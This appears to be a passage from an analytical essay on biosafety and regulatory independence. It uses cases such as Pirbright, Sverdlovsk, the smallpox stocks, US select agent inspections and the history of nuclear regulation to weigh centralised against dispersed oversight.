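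"We acted like an army," one Korean official told The Japan Times. The government called the meeting, set the goal and decided which kits were good enough, while competing companies made them and many laboratories ran them. If one company's kit had been faulty, laboratories could have kept using the others. This arrangement is close to a moderate hierarchy. South Korea had prepared for it after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome in 2015 by creating an emergency procedure for approving tests and encouraging private firms to develop them. It also traced contacts energetically, so the number of test makers can't explain all of the difference between the two epidemics.

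Removing approval checks also has dangers. The FDA's approval rule had been too strict for one kind of test, but its rule for antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, was too loose. In March 2020 it allowed companies to sell them without its authorisation. Many poor tests reached the market, and by May the agency had tightened its rules again.

The CDC's own weaknesses may also have contributed, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The inspectors found that the agency lacked guidance for developing a test kit, an established way to send more staff to the lead laboratory, and a quality management system that covered all its laboratories. BuzzFeed News questions whether the small laboratory deserved the blame it received in an early internal summary, since Congress and the CDC's leaders had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades.

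Any laboratory could have produced a contaminated component, but this mistake became a national failure because the country depended on one developer. The FDA's rule then kept others from fixing it.

### Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads so easily among cattle, sheep and pigs that a single outbreak can close a country's export markets. Britain therefore kept its work with the live virus on one site, at Pirbright in Surrey. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health studied and diagnosed the disease there, and Merial, a private company, made vaccine next door. The two had separate buildings and managers but shared drains for their waste water.

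Each organisation treated its waste before releasing it into those drains, which led to the institute's final treatment plant. Live virus escaped in the summer of 2007. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found damaged pipes, tree roots and unsealed manholes. They thought virus had probably leaked from the drains into the soil during heavy rain, and that builders' lorries had then carried contaminated mud onto a road near the first farm to report the disease.

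A farmer a few miles from Pirbright reported sick cattle on 2 August, before anyone at the site had noticed the leak. The institute, which was also the national diagnostic laboratory, confirmed foot-and-mouth the next day. Its scientists soon identified the virus as a strain from a 1967 outbreak. The strain no longer circulated among animals, but both the institute and Merial were using it. The institute had thus produced the main evidence that the virus came from its own site. It could hardly have concealed the outbreak, since farmers can see that their cattle are ill.

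The government quickly banned the movement of livestock. In early September ministers declared the outbreak over, but within days the disease reappeared. Eight farms had infected animals in total, and Britain did not regain its disease-free status until February 2008. An official review by Iain Anderson put the cost at £47 million for the government and £100 million for the livestock industry. The 2001 epidemic, which did not come from a British laboratory, cost about £8 billion.

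The institute, Merial and the research council that funded the institute knew the drains were in disrepair, but had discussed them for several years without agreeing who should pay for the work. The agriculture ministry licensed both the institute and Merial to handle the virus, but it was also one of the institute's main customers. Britain later changed this arrangement.

As with the three laboratories that shared one exhaust fan, each organisation at Pirbright could look after its own building, but nobody had both the clear duty and the money to maintain the drains they shared. The work was concentrated on one site, yet nobody was properly in charge of that site. A site manager with the power to close both organisations until someone repaired the drains might well have prevented the outbreak, so the case supports more hierarchy at that level.

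Putting the institute and the company on separate sites would have ended the argument over the drains, but it would have created a second place from which the virus could leak. Sharing a site also made the leak easy to trace to that site, because the virus was a laboratory strain and there was no other such laboratory nearby. But investigators could not prove which occupant had released the virus, although Merial was growing far more of it.

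### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union concentrated its military work on anthrax in closed compounds, both for efficiency and to hide that it was developing biological weapons in violation of a treaty it had joined. One compound was in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The army ran the laboratory, and the state that commanded the army also ran the hospitals, newspapers and police.

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air over the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Ken Alibek later held a senior post in the Soviet weapons programme before emigrating to the United States. He heard that one shift had removed a clogged filter and that the next had started work without replacing it. His account is second-hand, and nobody outside the programme has been able to confirm it.

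Patients began to fall ill within days, and local doctors were the first to notice. The pathologist Faina Abramova recognised anthrax at an autopsy before the middle of the month. Officials said that people had caught it from infected meat, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it by eating them. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, but Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg kept tissue samples and their own notes.

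American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory, but the charge was easy to dismiss because it came from the Soviet Union's main rival. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented the official version to scientists in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths and blaming bad meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the Western scientists who found this plausible at the time.

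Meselson changed his mind after he and his colleagues investigated in the city in 1992 and 1993, once the Soviet Union had dissolved. They published their findings in *Science* in 1994. They had no official case files, so they relied on an administrative list of 68 people who had died, interviews with relatives and survivors, visits to the cemetery, and pathologists' notes. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived.

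They then tried to find out where each patient had been during the day in the first week of April. Most of the patients whose locations they could map had lived, worked or attended military classes in a narrow strip that ran from the military compound about four kilometres south to the edge of the city. Anthrax had also killed sheep and cows in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant about 50 kilometres away.

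Meselson's team then compared the strip with weather records from the city's airport. On Monday 2 April, shortly before the first patients fell ill, the wind had blown steadily from the north, along the strip. Bad meat could not easily explain this pattern, because families buy meat in many places and share it with their children, yet the victims were clustered along a straight line and none was a child. Abramova, Grinberg and two colleagues had meanwhile examined material from 42 autopsies and found that these victims had caught the disease by inhalation.

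None of this evidence would have been enough alone, since a cluster of deaths near a laboratory might be chance, and so might a north wind. The explanation is convincing because the victims, the animals and the weather all point to the same place on the same day, and because the evidence came from people and records with different purposes. The airport, for example, measured the wind for reasons unrelated to the army.

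Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, 13 years after the anthrax release. Scientific proof came two years later. At least 66 people died. An honest warning on the first day might have saved some of them, because antibiotics work much better against inhaled anthrax before severe symptoms appear.

Centralisation hid this accident but may not have caused it, since a careless handover between shifts could happen in any laboratory. Secrecy could have added to the danger beforehand by keeping out outside inspectors, but nobody has the records to show that it did. The concealment was serious because one government controlled both the laboratory and nearly every institution that might have contradicted it. That control was incomplete. Two pathologists disobeyed, families remembered, and evidently no one thought to remove the airport's weather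 records.

### The smallpox stocks

Preventing a laboratory outbreak was a better reason to consolidate the smallpox virus than secrecy. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and from then on a laboratory was the most likely source of a new epidemic. In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories were known to hold the virus. The WHO, which had coordinated the eradication campaign, urged them to destroy their stocks or transfer them to a few approved centres.

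Henry Bedson's laboratory at the University of Birmingham was due to give up its smallpox work at the end of 1978, because the WHO would not accept it as one of its approved smallpox centres. In August of that year Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above, fell ill. Hospital doctors identified smallpox about two weeks later. By then few British doctors expected to see a case. Health officials isolated or vaccinated hundreds of people who might have met her, and only her mother caught the disease, in a mild form. Parker died in September, a few days after Bedson took his own life.

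An official inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter traced the infection to Bedson's laboratory and found serious safety weaknesses there. The inquiry concluded that the virus had most likely travelled up a service duct, but a court that tried the university for breaking safety law was not persuaded, and the route remains uncertain.

The danger in Birmingham came from a virus that was still in an ordinary university building. Consolidation didn't create that danger, but it may have briefly made it worse. Bedson had a deadline, and his laboratory was doing more work than usual to finish in time. Authorities that close dangerous laboratories should expect such a rush and reduce the work before the last months.

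The death in Birmingham gave other governments a strong reason to give up their stocks of smallpox virus. By 1984 only two places officially held the virus, the CDC in Atlanta and a government institute in Moscow, which later moved its collection to Siberia. Nobody has caught smallpox from either collection since.

Consolidation was probably worthwhile, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each of 75 laboratories had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year. The chance of at least one escape would be about 7.2 per cent a year. With two such laboratories it would be 0.2 per cent, and even if extra work raised the risk at each of them tenfold, it would be only about 2 per cent. The real probabilities are unknown, but the two remaining laboratories would have to be far more prone to escapes than the others to cancel the benefit.

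Only the CDC and the Russians were supposed to have the smallpox virus by 2014, but the official list of holders was wrong. In July of that year, Food and Drug Administration staff clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus near Washington found six old vials labelled as smallpox. According to National Geographic (2016), the vials had been in an NIH refrigerator since the 1970s. The CDC found live virus in two of them. It destroyed them the following year in the presence of WHO observers. No one had fallen ill, and the vials appeared never to have leaked.

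The vials show a weakness in how the consolidation was carried out, although it had not put them there. It relied on each country to declare its stocks, and a country could not declare vials that everyone had forgotten. The resulting list was wrong for thirty years, and it gave false reassurance, since people had no reason to search a cupboard for something that officially existed only in two other buildings. The remedy is to search for stocks as well as ask countries to declare them. Without consolidation, though, there would presumably have been many more such collections, and a forgotten vial would have been harder to recognise as a mistake.

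A more serious objection is that, according to Alibek, the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the two countries trusted to guard the virus. If he is right, consolidation took the virus away from many laboratories that had no such purpose and left an illegal weapons programme in place. It still prevented the accidents those laboratories might have had, and a Soviet government that wanted a weapon would have kept its stock under any arrangement. Consolidation reduced the risk from carelessness, but it relied on the honesty of two governments, and the Soviet government had falsely blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat.

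## Who inspects the laboratories, and whether dispersal is safer

The CDC runs one of the two laboratories that officially hold smallpox. It also inspects American laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, a job it shares with the Department of Agriculture, which runs laboratories too. Inspectors at both agencies therefore have to judge their own colleagues' work.

### The inspectors' own laboratories

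The Federal Select Agent Program dates from a law Congress passed in 1996 after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. At first it covered only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended it to anyone who keeps or uses a "select agent", meaning a pathogen or toxin on an official list that had 66 entries in 2017. The CDC covers agents that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers those that threaten animals and crops. Anthrax falls under both. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) counted 276 registered laboratories, 238 with the CDC and 38 with APHIS. Inspectors visit before they grant or renew a registration, which lasts up to three years, and aim to visit at least once during that period.

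In 2014 the CDC had accidents of the kind its inspectors are supposed to prevent elsewhere. Staff failed to kill anthrax bacteria before passing them to colleagues who worked with less protection. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate case in which a CDC influenza laboratory contaminated a fairly harmless bird-flu strain with the deadly H5N1 and sent it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. Scientists there, not inspectors, found the contamination, and about six weeks passed before the CDC's leaders heard of it. A recipient also discovered the mistake at Dugway a year later. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs* adds a failure to inactivate Ebola virus, which may have exposed a laboratory worker.

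The program referred some laboratories to the health department's inspector general for failing to kill pathogens completely, but GAO found that it did not refer the health department's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014. From 2003 to 2016, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them federal. This doesn't prove favouritism, because federal laboratories may have been a small share of the total or may have broken fewer rules. The two missing referrals are stronger evidence, because the program had referred other laboratories for similar failures.

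The agencies had already tried to solve the problem by inspecting each other. In 2012 they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. Later that year, APHIS still led at least three inspections of laboratories that its own department owned or operated. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change, and the program had no procedure for detecting the mistake.

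By September 2020 the agencies had acted on all 11 of GAO's recommendations. Under a joint procedure from December 2017, the CDC leads inspections of laboratories that APHIS owns, APHIS leads inspections of the CDC's, and the two directors check the schedule every two weeks. The procedure is narrower than the rule APHIS had broken. One of the three inspections was at a laboratory of the Agricultural Research Service, a different agency in the same department, and the procedure doesn't seem to forbid another like it. Mutual inspection also gives each agency a reason to go easy on the other, which will soon be inspecting it. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations about independence.

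The inspections had other problems besides a lack of independence. Experts and laboratory staff told GAO that inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and checking details such as whether "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. These checks were meant to prevent theft, but nobody had reported a theft since 2003, and a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Senior APHIS officials said it was much easier to check for locks on doors than to tell whether staff were working safely. Scientific American highlighted the case of a physical security expert who had to inspect ventilation systems.

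The program also didn't test whether a laboratory's method of killing pathogens worked, because it considered such testing the laboratory's responsibility. An inspector from a fully independent agency, using the same checklist, would have missed the fault at Dugway too. Regulations issued in January 2017 added requirements for validating these methods. Inspectors now set their priorities partly by each laboratory's recorded violations. This is sensible as long as earlier inspectors found the violations that occurred.

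One argument for leaving the inspectors where they are is that they can ask CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar techniques. CDC officials also say that being part of an office that handles emergencies helped them respond quickly to the Dugway shipments. But the same officials try to limit how often they consult those scientists, to avoid suspicions of a conflict of interest.

### Britain after Pirbright

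Before the escape from Pirbright, Britain's agriculture ministry, Defra, licensed and inspected the site while also paying for most of the institute's work. Britain separated the two roles afterwards. Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, concluded that an independent regulator with the necessary technical knowledge, on receiving Merial's letters about the state of the drains, would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked and would have considered enforcement.

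Nobody can test that modest claim. When Parliament's Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee asked whether the regulatory system was principally to blame, a witness named Coulson said no, according to its *Minutes of Evidence*. He thought a chain of events had caused the outbreak, and said officials had known of regulatory problems at the site and were working on them. Both men could be right. An independent inspector might have forced the owners to repair the drains, but could not have given the institute the money it lacked for the work.

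Callaghan also found that several regulators with different rules were inspecting the same laboratories, duplicating some work but leaving gaps in the assessment of risk. He recommended one set of rules for human and animal pathogens and one inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which has no pathogen laboratories of its own to protect. The HSE has inspected Pirbright and the other animal-pathogen laboratories since April 2008. According to the UK Government, work with live virus could not resume across the rest of the Pirbright site until the HSE had inspected it.

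Callaghan didn't get everything he wanted. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* explains that Defra and the Scottish and Welsh governments went on issuing the licences after 2008. It adds that the single set of rules proved impossible because the powers come from different Acts and partly belong to the devolved governments. Instead, the HSE and these governments worked out revised arrangements, to start in April 2015, that needed no new law. The earlier split between licensing and inspection may not have reduced safety much, since a laboratory had to satisfy both a licensing body and a separate inspectorate. The HSE recovers part of its costs from the laboratories it inspects, but this threatens its independence less than it might seem to, because a laboratory that dislikes the verdict can't hire another inspector.

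It is hard to say whether Britain is safer as a result. Callaghan mentions an earlier outbreak near Pirbright, in 1960, that people also attributed to the laboratory. If a site has one escape every 47 years on average, it has about a two in three chance of going 18 years without one even if nothing improves. A period without escapes since 2007 would therefore be weak evidence that the new inspectorate has made the site safer.

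Some remedies stop short of full separation. Switzerland permanently handed the inspection of one laboratory to another jurisdiction because the laboratory and its regulator belonged to the same hierarchy.

### The committee down the corridor

National inspectors visit laboratories every year or two, which is too rarely to make the decisions about experiments that come up every week. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees make many of these decisions. Since 1976, scientists at institutions with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have generally needed such a committee's approval to alter the DNA of a laboratory organism. Each committee is made up of scientists, safety specialists and at least two people from outside the institution.

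Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* follows the work of Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who joined the committee at Virginia Tech in 2007. The NIH soon found that the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman became its chair. He read protocols of 50 to 100 pages, sent each to members who knew the subject, and looked for a reviewer at another university when no member did. The committee considered the building, the scientist's experience and the staff's training, which is the local knowledge that Hayek thought a central planner would miss.

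But Adelman was seeking tenure at the time, and sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their work wasn't safe enough. Scientists like them would vote on his tenure. He came to believe that committees can be effective if the chair is committed and the university backs them. Both conditions depend on the institution under review.

Edward Hammond, an activist who monitored research on biological weapons, asked 390 committees for their minutes in 2004. Many refused, although the NIH required them to supply minutes on request, and he says Utah State University had no record of its committee ever meeting. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of those that replied approved some research without the full committee or did not train their members. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to make sure that the relevant experiments reached the committee.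 Committees that didn't reply may well have been worse.

Undark repeated Hammond's request to eight institutions in the New York area in late 2021. None had sent minutes after six weeks. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. The meetings that Undark's reporter managed to attend did involve some real scrutiny. At Columbia University, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study the viruses behind SARS and MERS could keep the two from mixing. Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to post their minutes online, which should make them easier to obtain, but minutes won't reveal an experiment that never reached the committee.

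An NIH official told Undark that the agency doesn't audit the committees, because that "isn't really our role as a funder". The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who has long wanted stricter rules, sees a built-in conflict of interest, because the institution that does the research also judges it. But he has sat on the committee at Rutgers University for 20 years and says that it works well. The biosafety consultant Barbara Johnson thinks weak programmes are rare, because an institution has a lot to lose from an accident. These opinions are compatible, since most committees could be good even if nobody outside knows which ones are not.

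Boston also requires all research at biosafety level 3 or 4 to be approved by an independent committee convened by the city's health commission, and the city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest projects. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, says that these rules slow research down and don't necessarily make anyone safer. She may be right about the university's careful proposals, but the extra approval matters most when a university is too keen on a proposal to judge it fairly.

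### Sixty sites

Good inspection makes each laboratory safer, but the total risk also depends on how many laboratories there are. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, still the latest edition, found 69 laboratories at BSL-4, the highest biosafety level, in 27 countries. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The total had been 59 two years earlier.

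Suppose for illustration that there are 60 sites and that each has a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape in a year, independently of the others. Nobody has measured that figure. The chance of at least one escape is then

1 − 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 0.113

or about 11 per cent a year. With six sites it would be about 1.2 per cent. On this calculation, dispersal is plainly more dangerous, and the same reasoning supported consolidating the smallpox stocks.

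The calculation assumes that a laboratory's risk doesn't depend on how much work it does, which is reasonable for a leaking drain or a failed air filter. But 69.3 per cent of the incidents in a survey that Garbuglia and colleagues cite involved procedural errors by staff, and people make more errors when they do more work. Suppose that the 60 sites each do 100 experiments a year and that all the risk comes from the experiments. If six large sites took over all 6,000, each would do ten times as much work and have about a 2 per cent chance of an escape. The total chance of an escape would still be 11 per cent, so closing 54 laboratories would not have reduced it.

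The risk probably comes partly from the building and partly from the work. If each accounts for half of a site's risk, moving all the experiments to six sites lowers the total risk to about 6.4 per cent, while spreading them over 120 sites raises it to about 16 per cent. A large site might do better than this because its staff practise more often and it can afford its own engineers, or worse because one bad procedure affects a thousand experiments. Real laboratories vary widely in size. Of the 46 for which King's College London had floor areas, 22 were smaller than a singles tennis court and nine were over 1,000 square metres.

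New sites may also be less careful than old ones. If 15 of the 60 have a 1 per cent chance of an escape and the other 45 keep to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one escape rises to about 21 per cent. Closing all 45 of the better laboratories would still leave it at 14 per cent, whereas bringing the other 15 up to the 0.2 per cent standard would return it to the original 11. There is some reason to fear that new sites will be less careful, because King's College London reports that most of the planned laboratories will be in countries with relatively low scores for stability and effective governance. But these scores rate countries rather than individual laboratories, and a new laboratory in a badly governed country could still have better drains than the one at Pirbright had.

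The figure of 60 leaves out the laboratories where scientists usually do work like the bird-flu experiment. They call these BSL-3+ laboratories, meaning level 3 laboratories with extra precautions, and King's College London found 57 of them. No international guidance defines the extra precautions, and the Biological Weapons Convention's reporting system requires governments to declare BSL-4 laboratories but not BSL-3+ ones.

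No one chose the present degree of dispersal. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that separate US agencies built laboratories to suit their own missions and budgets, and that in 2014 no federal body was responsible for overall planning. GAO had recommended in 2009 that a single body work out how many the country needed. Fear of the next epidemic is a reasonable motive for building laboratories, and a country with its own can identify a virus without waiting for another country to do it. But identifying a virus doesn't require making a more dangerous one, so governments could spread diagnostic work widely and keep the experiments most likely to start a pandemic in a few places.

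About three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories with a known location are in or planned for built-up areas. Moving them away from these areas would reduce the harm from an agent that doesn't spread far between people, such as anthrax, more than the harm from a virus that an infected technician can carry onto a train.

### What nobody has counted

An observed escape rate would be better than an invented 0.2 per cent, but calculating one requires the number of escapes and the number of laboratories, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Garbuglia and colleagues report that there is no comprehensive international register, and that other counts of BSL-4 laboratories range from 43, by the WHO, to 110. At 0.2 per cent per site, the yearly risk of an escape would be about 8 per cent with 43 laboratories and 20 per cent with 110. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Two American counts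 from 2007 and 2008 found 11 and 12 such laboratories in the United States, while GAO found five. Leaving out laboratories that were unfinished or unconfirmed lowers both of the higher counts to seven.

The survey that produced the 69.3 per cent figure found 309 incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021, or about 14 a year. The true number is surely higher, since many laboratories have no duty to report incidents and face no penalty for failing to do so. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that even the American total for one type of accident, incomplete inactivation, was unknown for 2003 to 2015. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. The release of *Brucella* bacteria in Lanzhou, China, in 2019 would count as one incident, but the city had reported 10,528 cases by late 2020.

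Comparing laboratories by their recorded accidents can make the more dangerous one look safer. If a well-inspected laboratory has ten accidents and records nine, while a badly inspected one has thirty and records three, the second looks three times as safe. A rise in reports after a reform may mean that the reform is working, but outsiders can't confirm that from the laboratories' own reports.

### One regulator

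Proposals for an independent American regulator are almost as old as genetic engineering. In the 1970s Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a commission to regulate the technology, and the major scientific organisations helped to defeat his bill. Ebright wants an independent federal agency with legal powers. The safety specialist David Gillum told Undark that perhaps the NIH shouldn't police itself, and he has since joined other specialists in proposing a national agency for biosafety and biosecurity. In Congress, Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board that must approve high-risk life sciences research before federal agencies could fund it. The board would judge proposals rather than inspect laboratories.

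The executive branch has also concentrated on funding. President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 stopped federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain countries, suspended it elsewhere until there was a new policy, and asked for a plan to govern research without federal funding. The policy that followed in July 2026 includes an independent third-party review, which could correct a funding agency that is too favorable to a project. The review doesn't change who inspects the laboratory once work has begun, when inspectors can find faults that don't appear in the proposal.

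There is even less oversight internationally. The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 mentions managing biological risk in laboratories only twice, according to RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025). Countries do not have to report their BSL-4 laboratories to any international body with a mandate to oversee them. RAND proposes that the WHO or a similar body keep a list of these laboratories, that countries be required to report accidents as they already report dangerous outbreaks, and that outside experts assess laboratories every other year in countries that agree to it. Garbuglia and colleagues go further and call for an independent international auditor.

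A reporting duty would make concealment a breach of the rules, but it wouldn't have made the Soviet government tell the truth about Sverdlovsk. Voluntary assessments will mostly reach the laboratories that need them least. The United States, which has more BSL-4 laboratories for infected animals than all other countries together, announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. A lack of written guidance may not be the problem either. EPTA's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarises a GAO comparison of G20 members, notes that almost all the countries examined already had public guidance similar to that of the United States, though documentation varied widely.

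Within one country, the case for a single inspectorate is strong where the current inspectors answer to the laboratories' owners. A single body could also keep the only complete register of laboratories and accidents, cover private companies that take no federal money, and offer specialists a career. It would spare laboratories the duplicate visits that Callaghan described.

However, a single inspectorate would use the same checklist everywhere. If it checked vial counts but not drains, faulty drains could go unnoticed in every laboratory in the country, and there would be no second inspectorate whose results could expose the mistake. A regulator set up after an incident is especially likely to focus on preventing the same kind of incident. American inspectors concentrated on theft because terrorism had prompted Congress to create and expand their program, while British inspectors concentrated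 on safety because their work began with the smallpox outbreak in Birmingham. The new body would also take years to build the expertise that CDC inspectors can now find in their own agency.

Most of these objections apply to a regulator that no one checks. They are much weaker if local committees keep the power to stop an experiment and outside auditors reinspect some laboratories without seeing the first report. Britain had part of this protection in the years after 2008, when the HSE inspected laboratories and other bodies licensed them. In the United States, moving the inspectors out of the CDC and APHIS would take an act of Congress, but the GAO or another outside auditor could start repeating a sample of their inspections much sooner.

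## What nuclear, aviation and financial regulators show

Congress has separated a safety regulator from its parent agency before. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which for twenty years had both promoted nuclear power and decided whether reactors were safe, much as the CDC now runs laboratories and inspects them. Japan kept both tasks in one ministry until the Fukushima accident of 2011. These two cases favour separation, but aviation and banking complicate the argument. The world's aviation authorities were separate from one another but still relied on one American judgement of the Boeing 737 MAX, and American banks before 2008 could choose among several regulators.

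### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from it, while still making weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these tasks proved incompatible within one agency. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published this history and may favor an account that makes it compare well with the AEC, but much of the evidence is what AEC officials said and did at the time.

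In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While AEC staff were still reviewing the application, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused the governor of Michigan's request for the panel's report.

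Part of that reactor's fuel melted in October 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt, and the panel hadn't predicted that fault, so the accident doesn't prove the panel right. The commissioner's explanation is better evidence of a conflict.

In 1957 Congress wrote the panel into law, made its reports on licences public and required public hearings. Congressional staff had also considered separate agencies but advised against them, mainly because they expected a purely regulatory agency to struggle to recruit qualified people.

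By the late 1960s companies were planning reactors so large that a molten core might break out of the containment building. Safety then depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water, but the AEC moved money from research on those systems to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the same break that had let out the original coolant. The model differed too much from a real reactor for the tests to be conclusive, but the AEC tried to keep the result quiet and withheld it even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. At the time, power companies wanted faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.

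The AEC may have been right about the equipment. When the reactor at Three Mile Island lost its coolant in 1979, the emergency cooling started as designed. The operators then turned it down, and the core melted. But the AEC had hidden an awkward test, which gave people a reason to doubt its other assurances.

Safety was only one motive for the breakup. After the 1973 oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could license reactors faster. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law to 11 October 1974 and the opening of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to 19 January 1975. The AEC's research and promotion work went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

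Walker and Wellock think that plans for developing the industry could not override the NRC's judgement on safety as easily. Separation didn't help the NRC foresee accidents, though. Two months after the NRC opened, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The Three Mile Island accident also happened while the NRC was the regulator.

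### The NRC since 2025

The 1974 law put the promoter and the regulator in different agencies, but both still belonged to a government with one president. The president could not direct the NRC because he could dismiss its commissioners only for a cause such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. SEJ's *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* adds that the White House now reviews all the agency's draft rules. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents may dismiss the heads of such agencies at will. In *Trump v. Cook* it made an exception, five to four, for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, according to DLA Piper (2026).

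The administration argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blocks reactors it should allow. According to its May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so, including pollution from other fuels. The comparison overstates the NRC's part, because power companies also cancelled many reactors when demand grew more slowly than they expected and costs rose. But an agency with no duty to promote nuclear power may well give too little weight to the benefits of the reactors it prevents.

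The order requires a decision on any new reactor within 18 months. It also reduces the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had questioned the Detroit reactor, to the minimum the law allows. The minimum exists only because Congress wrote the panel into law in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports the NRC narrowed the panel's role in November 2026.

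The NRC also has fewer staff. One commissioner told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, although the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay.

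A new rule lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the NRC will judge some reactors partly on evidence from the agency that promotes them. The NRC says in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* that it will still review every application independently and that its safety requirements are unchanged. Reusing good data is sensible if reviewers can challenge it, but Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that an Energy Department official told colleagues in 2025 to assume the NRC would do whatever they told it.

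The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely unless others make up for the NRC's lost independence. Courts can still strike down an unlawful licence, but usually only after the NRC has granted it. Insurers can charge careless operators more. A defender of the ruling could answer that the NRC is now easier to correct, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. That helps if the commission is too timid, but it also means the commission can no longer check a president who is in a hurry.

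### Fukushima's regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down, parliament appointed a commission of ten people from outside government. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the commission held 900 hours of hearings.

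The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. Without power, the operators could not cool the reactors. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, while the plant was designed for roughly six. The company showed NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

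In the early 1990s, regulators considered whether plants should plan for a long power failure, and asked the power companies to write the explanation of why they needn't. Later, NISA learned of measures that the American NRC had ordered after the attacks of September 2001 to keep reactors cool if a fire or explosion destroyed much of a plant, but it didn't pass them on. The commission thought the accident might have been prevented if TEPCO had adopted these measures.

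The commission, quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, concluded that the disaster was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It blamed the organisations more than the competence of any individual.

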